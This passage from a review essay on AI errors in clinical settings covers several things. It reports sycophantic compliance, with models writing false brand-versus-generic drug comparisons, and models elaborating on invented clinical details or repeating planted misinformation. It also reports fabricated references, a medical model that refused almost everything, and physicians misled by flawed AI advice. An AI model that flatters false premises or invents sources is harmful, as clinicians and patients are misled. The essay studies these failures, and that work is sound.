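which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. For a drug dose, a hospital might want a threshold of 99%, which means a penalty of 99 points.

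Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then among the strongest models. The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but not enough. With 3 or 9 points at stake, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

The same experiment shows why a developer might reject a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5 under ordinary scoring, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer version would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

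This is good evidence that common scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause it. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. Developers can also penalise errors in their own training whatever the public leaderboards do, and GPT-5-mini's high rate of abstention suggests that OpenAI had found a way to encourage abstaining. The scheme from Kalai and colleagues also treats all errors as equally serious, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In medicine, recommending an overdose would need a very different penalty from misspelling a syndrome.

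### Tuning on human preferences

To tune a model on human ratings, developers have people compare pairs of answers. They train software to predict which answer people prefer, then train the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is true, and if they favour detailed, confident and friendly answers, the model will learn to produce them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how rewards for length and confidence push a model towards detailed fabrication. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* attributes sycophancy to the same stage of training.

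Sycophancy can produce false medical statements even when the model has the right information. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write about 50 drugs as if the brand name and the generic name belonged to different products, for example by explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that all five models could match the names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama model did best but rejected only 21.

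Changing the instructions helped. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When they also prompted them to recall how the two names were related, both models rejected 47 and gave the right reason. The smaller Llama model mostly refused without explaining why. Chen and colleagues point out that such reminders don't scale, because whoever writes the instructions must know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

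Further training had a broader effect. After training on 300 illogical requests paired with suitable refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, up from 12. The smaller Llama model went from 30 to 99. Both also rejected more illogical requests about singers, writers and places, and their scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed. However, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as an acceptable balance, but users would soon abandon a clinical tool that refused a quarter of reasonable requests. The sample of 20 is small, though.

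These models are old, and newer ones may resist such an obvious trap. The study also can't show that tuning on human ratings caused the compliance, because it didn't include a model without this tuning. Training models to follow instructions would probably have a similar effect. But tuning on ratings can also reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to research cited in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues.

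For clinicians, the risk lies in questions that contain a mistake. A tired doctor who confuses two drug names and asks why one is safer may get a well-written justification instead of a correction. The answer can also shift toward an opinion the clinician has stated.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can now partly observe what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a simplified copy of the model from "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested their conclusions by turning features up or down in the original model.

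Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in a language model that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so nothing suppressed the default and the model declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppressed the default and the model answered "basketball". When they artificially turned up the familiar-name features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

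The system can fail when a question contains a familiar name but asks for an unfamiliar fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers reduced the activity of these features enough, the model declined to answer.

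A question about a well-known drug might go wrong in the same way. Warfarin is one of the most written-about drugs in medicine, so a model would recognize its name, but it might not have learned about a rare interaction. If recognizing the name is enough to suppress "I don't know", the model would answer confidently when the clinician most needs a warning. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about people's names.

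Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often had to turn features far above their natural levels to change an answer, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Later work on other models is partly consistent with this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models on answerable questions and on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before each model produced its first word, the researchers compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question chosen at random, the difference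 between these scores correctly identified the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could not answer, yet they still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers increased the model's tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduced it too little. Amplifying the later components, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the unsupported answers. But a small add-on program that read the activity of all these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves.

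In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention was the default and familiarity switched it off, whereas in the ten open models the push towards answering came first and the correction came late. The two studies used different models and methods, and neither tested this mechanism on clinical questions. In both accounts, a model can contain a usable signal that it lacks an answer and still give one. This is compatible with the statistical argument, because a model may be unable to tell which of 100 figures is right and still carry a signal that the question is unfamiliar.

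### Answers with citations

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, because the software needs to find only one mention. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The doctor's blood thinner question from the first section can illustrate several ways an answer with citations can still be wrong.

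A language model that searches for sources before answering may retrieve the wrong passage. Search programs usually rank passages by how closely they resemble the question. If a doctor asks what dose of a drug to give a patient with kidney failure, a paragraph on the usual dose may resemble the question more closely than a table on kidney failure does. The model then reports the paragraph accurately, but the dose is for other patients. If the doctor opens the linked source, it will seem to confirm the answer because it does give that dose.

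The text given to a model can also be false. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that put more than a million prompts to nine leading models and found that they could repeat false medical claims the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. Specialised training does not guarantee that a model will avoid this, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. One medical model, MediPhi, never accepted the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost anything. The tendency to repeat false claims matters for tools that summarise records. If the false angina diagnosis in the London patient's notes had gone unnoticed, the next summary might well have included it.

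Sometimes the search finds the right passage but the model misreads it, for example by taking a dose from the wrong row of a table. Cossio calls output that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. In Cossio's example, an article says the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. A doctor can catch this kind of error by opening the source, but not by checking only that the title looks relevant.

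Finally, the model may attach a citation to an answer that came from somewhere else. It predicts a reference number the same way it predicts other text, and nothing in the basic procedure forces the sentence before it to follow from the source. The model can therefore give the usual dose because that dose is common in its training text, then cite a guideline on kidney disease because the subject is right. GPT-4 similarly supported early HIV treatment in meningitis by citing a guideline that advises against it. The doctor can catch this error too by reading the source, though confirming that a long guideline does not contain a claim may take a while.

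A model may also fill a gap in its sources without flagging it. In two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used, the text given to the models lacked the information needed to answer some questions, and some of the unsupported answers came from these sets. The models were much smaller than those behind leading clinical tools, which may do better.

### Tone and probability

A language model's tone comes largely from the text it learned to imitate and from later tuning. Drug labels and guidelines are mostly written in flat, assured sentences, so a model that imitates them fluently will sound assured whether or not the dose is right. A colleague's confident tone is better evidence, because people who are unsure of a dose usually hesitate, and those who bluff too often get a reputation for it.

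The probabilities inside a model can be more informative than its prose. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But clinicians don't normally see these probabilities, and asking the model to state its confidence may not help much. Kalai and colleagues report that most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. All of them scored below 30% on the exam at the time, and newer models are far more capable.

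The following table uses made-up figures to show how poor calibration affects someone who relies on tone. A tool answers 1,000 questions about doses, and the second column gives the confidence a reader would probably infer from the wording.

| Wording | Confidence a reader infers | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dose is ..." | 95% | 800 | 640 | 160 | 80% |
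| "The dose is probably ..." | 75% | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| "I'm not certain, but ..." | 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Total | | 1,000 | 775 | 225 | 77.5% |

The tone is somewhat useful, because the assured answers are right more often than the hesitant ones. But the assured answers are right less often than their tone suggests, and the hesitant ones are right more often. Of the 800 assured answers, 160 are wrong, whereas 40 would be wrong if they were as reliable as they sound.

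A busy doctor who looked up only the answers that sound doubtful would make 200 checks and find 65 of the 225 errors. The doctor would miss the other 160, all of which are in the tool's most confident wording.

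## How often current models make errors that matter clinically

In the most detailed recent test, the best general-purpose model gave advice with the potential for severe harm in about 9% of cases. Across all the systems tested, most of the severe errors were failures to include something the patient needed. Error rates in other tests range from under 3% to more than 80%, mainly because the researchers set different tasks and counted different things. These figures don't measure how many patients come to harm.

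### Potential harm in requests for specialist advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the NOHARM test (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). The latest version, from July 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval.

The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They built 100 cases from these, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed enough details that nobody could identify the patients. Eight language models proposed both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a steroid. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 possible actions remained.

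Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. The physicians followed the World Health Organization's scale, which defines severe harm roughly as harm that requires life-saving treatment, shortens life or causes major lasting damage. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Each tested model writes a plan in its own words, and another language model compares the plan with the rated list. This automated grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

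Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a severe error, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. The test therefore does not show that the tool from AMBOSS, a medical publisher, is safer than the other three, although AMBOSS advertises that it ranked first. Among the general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, had the highest, at almost one in four (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*). For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

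Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Harmful recommendations made up the rest, and invented facts can account for only some of those. In 37% of cases, leaving something out could cause severe harm. If four-fifths of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed something critical in about 7 of every 37 such cases, or roughly one in five.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful recommendation to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Its plan included checks every 15 minutes and a warning that the next reaction might be worse, so a doctor who seldom uses nivolumab could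 easily find it convincing.

The omission figures probably overstate the risk in practice somewhat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were follow-up arrangements or advice to the patient, which a doctor might have added anyway. The rates therefore describe the risk if a doctor follows the plan and adds nothing.

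A model's advice can also change when it shouldn't. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though performance fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A hospital that tests a tool on only one tidy version of each case may therefore overestimate how well it performs.

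Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians. The physicians scored higher with an AI assistant (GPT-5.4) than with ordinary references, but still lower than many of the AI systems did alone. They often left out good suggestions from the assistant. An error rate of 9% therefore doesn't suggest that a generalist would do better on such cases without the model.

Developers have tested newer systems since July, but the results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), by Doximity's chief medical officer, reports that the company's tool scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 the medical news and reference publisher Medscape announced a score of 88.6% on the second version of NOHARM, against 86.2% for the best competitor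 with a published result. Neither company gave a rate of severe harm. Medscape's figure appears to be the overall score, which combines correct and harmful advice of every severity, so the remaining 11.4% is not the share of answers that were dangerous.

A study led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions and counted their potentially harmful choices. The models made such choices 16.6% of the time, or 10.1% with a brief safety reminder (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

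### Clinical tools and retrieval

Specialised clinical tools outperform general chatbots on NOHARM, but Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on other tests in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate's AI tool 88.4%. The gap was wider on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools each scored just over 60%.

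A peer reviewer of the first draft objected to "fundamental flaws that undermine the validity of its conclusions" but conceded that general models may score highly on standard tests. Spichak, who covered the dispute for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, points to a larger gap, the scarcity of independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

Both results may be right, because an exam question has one correct answer, whereas NOHARM gives higher scores to complete plans. Scores also depend on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already contained detailed instructions. They also tested several clinical products by hand, as a doctor would use them. Wherever they could compare, scores were lower by hand than through the automated connection,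 so automated tests may overstate how well these products perform for clinicians.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, examined the narrower task of triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios with and without objective clinical data and varied details such as the patient's background to produce 960 prompts. OpenEvidence rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had underrated 51.6% in an earlier run of the same test.

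OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies when the prompt described only symptoms, and none when it included objective data. This is encouraging for hospital doctors, who usually have such data, but less so for a nurse taking a phone call. The 960 prompts are variations on 30 scenarios, so one or two difficult scenarios could account for all the misses.

Most of OpenEvidence's errors were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. It made this error for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, about the same as ChatGPT Health. This is safer than missing an emergency, but it can lead to needless visits and tests.

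Smaller studies of OpenEvidence fit the pattern of accurate but incomplete answers. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but rated them lower for comprehensiveness. The clinicians were also the study's authors, and they made only 80 evaluations. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found little overall difference between two medical tools with retrieval and a general model. It suggests that searches may fail for rare diseases because relevant evidence is scarce or hard to find.

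In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage at which retrieval goes wrong. They asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical exams, with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then judged the retrieved passages, the passages the models cited and the answers.

The search was the weakest part. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Retrieval lowered the share of answers that the experts judged factual, from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for the Llama model. When the search missed the evidence for an essential point, the models were also less likely to include that point than when they answered without searching, apparently because they relied on the passages they had.

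Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. About 11% of its references had not come from the search. The researchers checked some of these and could not confirm the existence of 13%. If the checked references were typical, GPT-4o invented one or two of every 100 references it gave, and the Llama model invented about a quarter of its references.

The researchers used a common research set-up, and commercial services may search better. In a further test, they improved the search and filtered out irrelevant passages. All nine models answered more accurately than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. Strong models may still need retrieval for facts that have changed since their training, and clinicians need sources they can check.

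### Invented details planted in the question

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested how six models respond to false information in a question. They wrote 300 vignettes, each containing one invented medical detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. A model failed if it elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the prompt cut the average from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words made no significant difference, which suggests the failures weren't mainly due to chance.

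The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had. With a warning, the rate fell to 7.67%, so GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the inventions but usually did not challenge them unless told to look out for them. Nobody seems to have repeated the test in published work on models released in 2026.

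The test measures how often a model builds on a mistake in the prompt, not how often clinicians make such mistakes, for example by mistyping a drug name.

The 2026 study of nine models described in the previous section included a planted falsehood that advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk (HLTH, *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that larger models tended to repeat false advice less often, with some exceptions.

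### General and medical models in a 2025 benchmark

The broadest comparison of general models with models specially trained on medical text is now out of date. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks that involved either medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. They counted any misleading medical content as hallucination. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

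This is compatible with NOHARM's finding that clinical tools outperform general models. The four tools in NOHARM search for evidence before answering, and such tools often use a strong general model to write the answer. The medical models in the 2025 benchmark were trained on medical text, and such models are usually much smaller than the leading general ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that broad knowledge and reasoning ability matter more for safety than specialised training. But size could explain much of the gap between the medical and general models, and a fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

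Telling a model to reason step by step before answering reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Many newer models reason this way without being told to, so they may already have most of the benefit.

Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. For example, a model might state that a drug caused a rash that appeared before the patient started taking it. The rare facts discussed in the previous section therefore explain only part of the problem.

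*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports different results after testing 15 models in ways designed to provoke failures. Medical models hallucinated slightly less than general models (64% versus 67%). Step-by-step reasoning made answers better organised but produced more logical errors, because a model that started from a false premise carried it through to the conclusion. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on whether the question is misleading.

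### Stated confidence and accuracy

There is little evidence on how well calibrated current models are on medical questions. NOHARM and the planted-detail tests score what the models write about the patient, but not the models' confidence in it.

The available evidence is indirect. In *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes models that gave unfamiliar kinds of patients the same numerical confidence score as textbook cases. The article gives no figures for how often this happened. In a related experiment, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question less than 8% of the time and another never did, until Lange's team changed how the models worked.

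The same article describes a study in which Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 29 vignettes to 21 models. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis but were much worse at listing the other conditions a doctor should still consider. A doctor who sees only one diagnosis may not order the test that would rule out another.

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In the triage test, OpenEvidence declined to give a level of urgency for 65 of the 960 prompts, all about patients who needed only routine care or could stay at home. It never declined in an emergency, even though it underrated a quarter of the emergencies described by symptoms alone.

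### Why the rates differ and how far models have improved

The percentages describe different failures on different sets of questions.

| Test | What counted as a failure | System | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM, as reported by Klaus and MacCarthy | An error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the plan | GPT-5.5 | 8.9% of cases |
| Jia and colleagues | Rating an emergency as less urgent than it was | OpenEvidence | 12.5% of emergencies |
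| Omar, Agbareia and colleagues | Accepting an invented detail | GPT-5, without a warning | 65% of runs |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | A hallucination | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning step by step | Under 3% of answers |

The figures of 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.9% for GPT-5.5 do not show that Gemini is safer. Both models answered the melanoma case, and Gemini gave the more dangerous advice. It also scored only 0.19 out of 1 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that OpenAI published with criteria for a good answer.

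Improvement is easier to judge when different generations of models take the same test. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists HealthBench Hard scores of 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 0.46 for GPT-5, from that August. The later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.40 and 0.42. The researchers were evaluating their own clinical assistant, which they scored at 0.68. These figures show a large gain within months and then no further gain, while GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the planted-detail test. The newest models are probably much better at difficult clinical questions than those of early 2025, but a higher general score doesn't guarantee that a particular kind of error has become rarer.

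Wu and colleagues say their figures should not be read as rates of events in real care. They chose cases that had led a doctor to consult a specialist, and everyday questions are probably easier. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) similarly criticizes claims that models match or surpass doctors, because narrow tests leave out much of the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

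The number of patients harmed by a model's errors depends on how often doctors correct them. As a made-up example, suppose doctors ask a model for 10,000 plans and 900 of them (9%) contain an error that could cause severe harm. If doctors correct 95% of these plans, 45 patients receive flawed care, but if they correct only half, 450 do. If one in ten of those patients is then severely harmed, that is about 5 patients in the first case and 45 in the second. The calculation leaves out any patients whom the model's advice saved from a mistake their doctor would otherwise have made.

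## Trials in which physicians were given wrong advice

Researchers can test how often physicians correct a model's errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In the main trial of this kind with a language model, physicians who received flawed advice in half their cases scored 14 percentage points lower than physicians who received sound advice. The errors hurt performance, but it is less clear whether the physicians would have done better with no advice or would have resisted the same mistakes from a colleague.

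### Earlier evidence from image reading

The earlier experiments used software that reads medical images. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

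| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when given a wrong suggestion. The figures compare ratings made after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences.

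The same review describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers made more errors of omission with it than without it, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it.

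A clinician reading an image can look again at the spot that the software marked, but checking a language model's written argument for a diagnosis can take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch.

### The trial in Pakistan

The trial with a language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

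Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their normal references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

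For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

| Outcome | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
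|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Scores varied more in the group given flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points, against 19.7), as would be expected if scores fell sharply on some cases and hardly changed on others.

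The averages in the flawed group mix three flawed cases with three sound ones, and some arithmetic gives a rough idea of the flawed cases alone. Suppose the physicians in that group scored 84.9% on their three sound cases, the same as the other group's average. To finish with 73.3% over all six, they must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones:

$$2 \times 73.3 - 84.9 = 61.7$$

Physicians scored an estimated 62% on the cases with flawed advice, 23 points lower than with sound advice. Doubling the adjusted difference instead gives a gap of 28 points. For the top-choice diagnosis, the same calculation also gives about 62%, compared with 90.5% with sound advice. Qazi and colleagues did not report these estimates in their abstract. The estimates assume that the two sets of three cases were equally hard and that an error in one case did not change how physicians treated the advice in another.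 If physicians who spotted an error then ignored good advice as well, part of the loss occurred in the cases with sound advice, and the true figure for the cases with flawed advice is higher than 62%.

Even 62% is far from blind acceptance, because a physician who adopted every planted diagnosis would have scored zero for the top choice in those cases, or half marks where the graders considered the diagnosis reasonable. Many physicians evidently reached the right answer, partly because about three in ten did not consult ChatGPT. If those physicians lost nothing, those who did consult it lost about 33 points per flawed case on the reasoning score (23 divided by 0.7).

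The scoring probably enlarged the main result. In the entry that MedPath reproduces, the most likely diagnosis earns up to 18 points and every other item earns at most 1. If graders gave one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence on each of the three diagnoses, a case was worth 30 points, 60% of them for the top diagnosis. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only 2 points and other items, such as a next step, up to 2 points. Under that scoring, a physician misled about the diagnosis could still have earned most of the points. The separate result for the top-choice diagnosis doesn't depend on this weighting, and it shows an effect in the same direction.

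### What the design leaves open

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap may be harm caused by the errors, and some may be a benefit that the group given bad advice missed, but the trial can't separate the two.

In another trial by the same team, 58 physicians with the same length of training scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. If unaided physicians would have scored as low as 43% on the six vignettes in the wrong-advice trial, even the 62% on flawed cases would be better than no advice. The comparison is loose because the cases and scoring may have differed, but it means the wrong-advice trial does not show that the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT.

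Studies of other AI systems do include an unaided baseline, and they suggest that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), predictions from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations also reduced accuracy to well below baseline. A language model's errors can probably lower accuracy too, at least in cases the doctor would have got right alone.

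The 50% error rate inflates the average loss. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in about 9% of GPT-5.5's plans. If flawed advice lowered scores by 23 points per case but occurred in only 9% of cases, the average score would fall by about 2 points instead of 12. The high error rate also gives physicians a good chance of becoming suspicious, because they see three wrong answers in an hour. Errors would be rarer in daily use, but the complacency that AHRQ describes might lead doctors to miss a larger share of them.

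Researchers also planted the errors in these trials, and models' real errors probably occur on different questions. A model is more likely to fail on a rare disease or an unusual interaction, which the doctor may also know little about. Such an error is harder to catch than one that any trained doctor should recognise, but it does less harm relative to no advice, because the doctor might have been wrong anyway. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, and a trial that tests a mistaken recommendation provides little evidence about whether doctors notice a missing one.

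The patients were fictitious. In a hospital, a test result or a patient's failure to improve might have exposed the wrong diagnosis, and a colleague might have questioned it. The participants also had no patient to protect and may have assumed that researchers would not give them bad advice, both of which would make them check less than usual. But they had about 12 uninterrupted minutes per case, which is more than many doctors get. It is hard to say which of these influences is strongest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support comes from written vignettes or similarly structured tasks, so other trials share this problem.

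*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant in the trial had received AI training, so there were no untrained physicians for comparison. A common reading of the trial, that AI training doesn't work, is therefore wrong. Training did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice, but it may have halved it or made no difference.

### Automation bias or bad information

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In *NEJM AI*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of bad information from any source. Doctors would presumably also reason less well after reading a misprinted textbook or hearing a confident mistake from a specialist, which nobody would call automation bias.

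*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

The best reply is that the physicians in Pakistan could have checked ChatGPT's output. They had the details of each case and conventional references, they had learned how to evaluate the output, and they were free to ignore it. The researchers also intended the errors to be ones that a trained doctor could identify. A physician who accepted such an error had received bad information, but had also shown automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it well enough.

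This reply holds only if the errors were as easy to identify as the researchers intended. High scores from an unaided group on the same three cases would have supported that, but the trial had no such group. The reply also doesn't show that physicians would have checked a colleague's advice any more carefully. The evidence so far favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the narrow question of cause.

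An experiment that puts two labels on identical advice leaves out several ways a chatbot's mistakes could be more dangerous than a colleague's. A chatbot lacks the hesitation and the reputation that help doctors judge a colleague, and it may mislead thousands of doctors. It can also attach references, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that supporting citations made physicians more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers.

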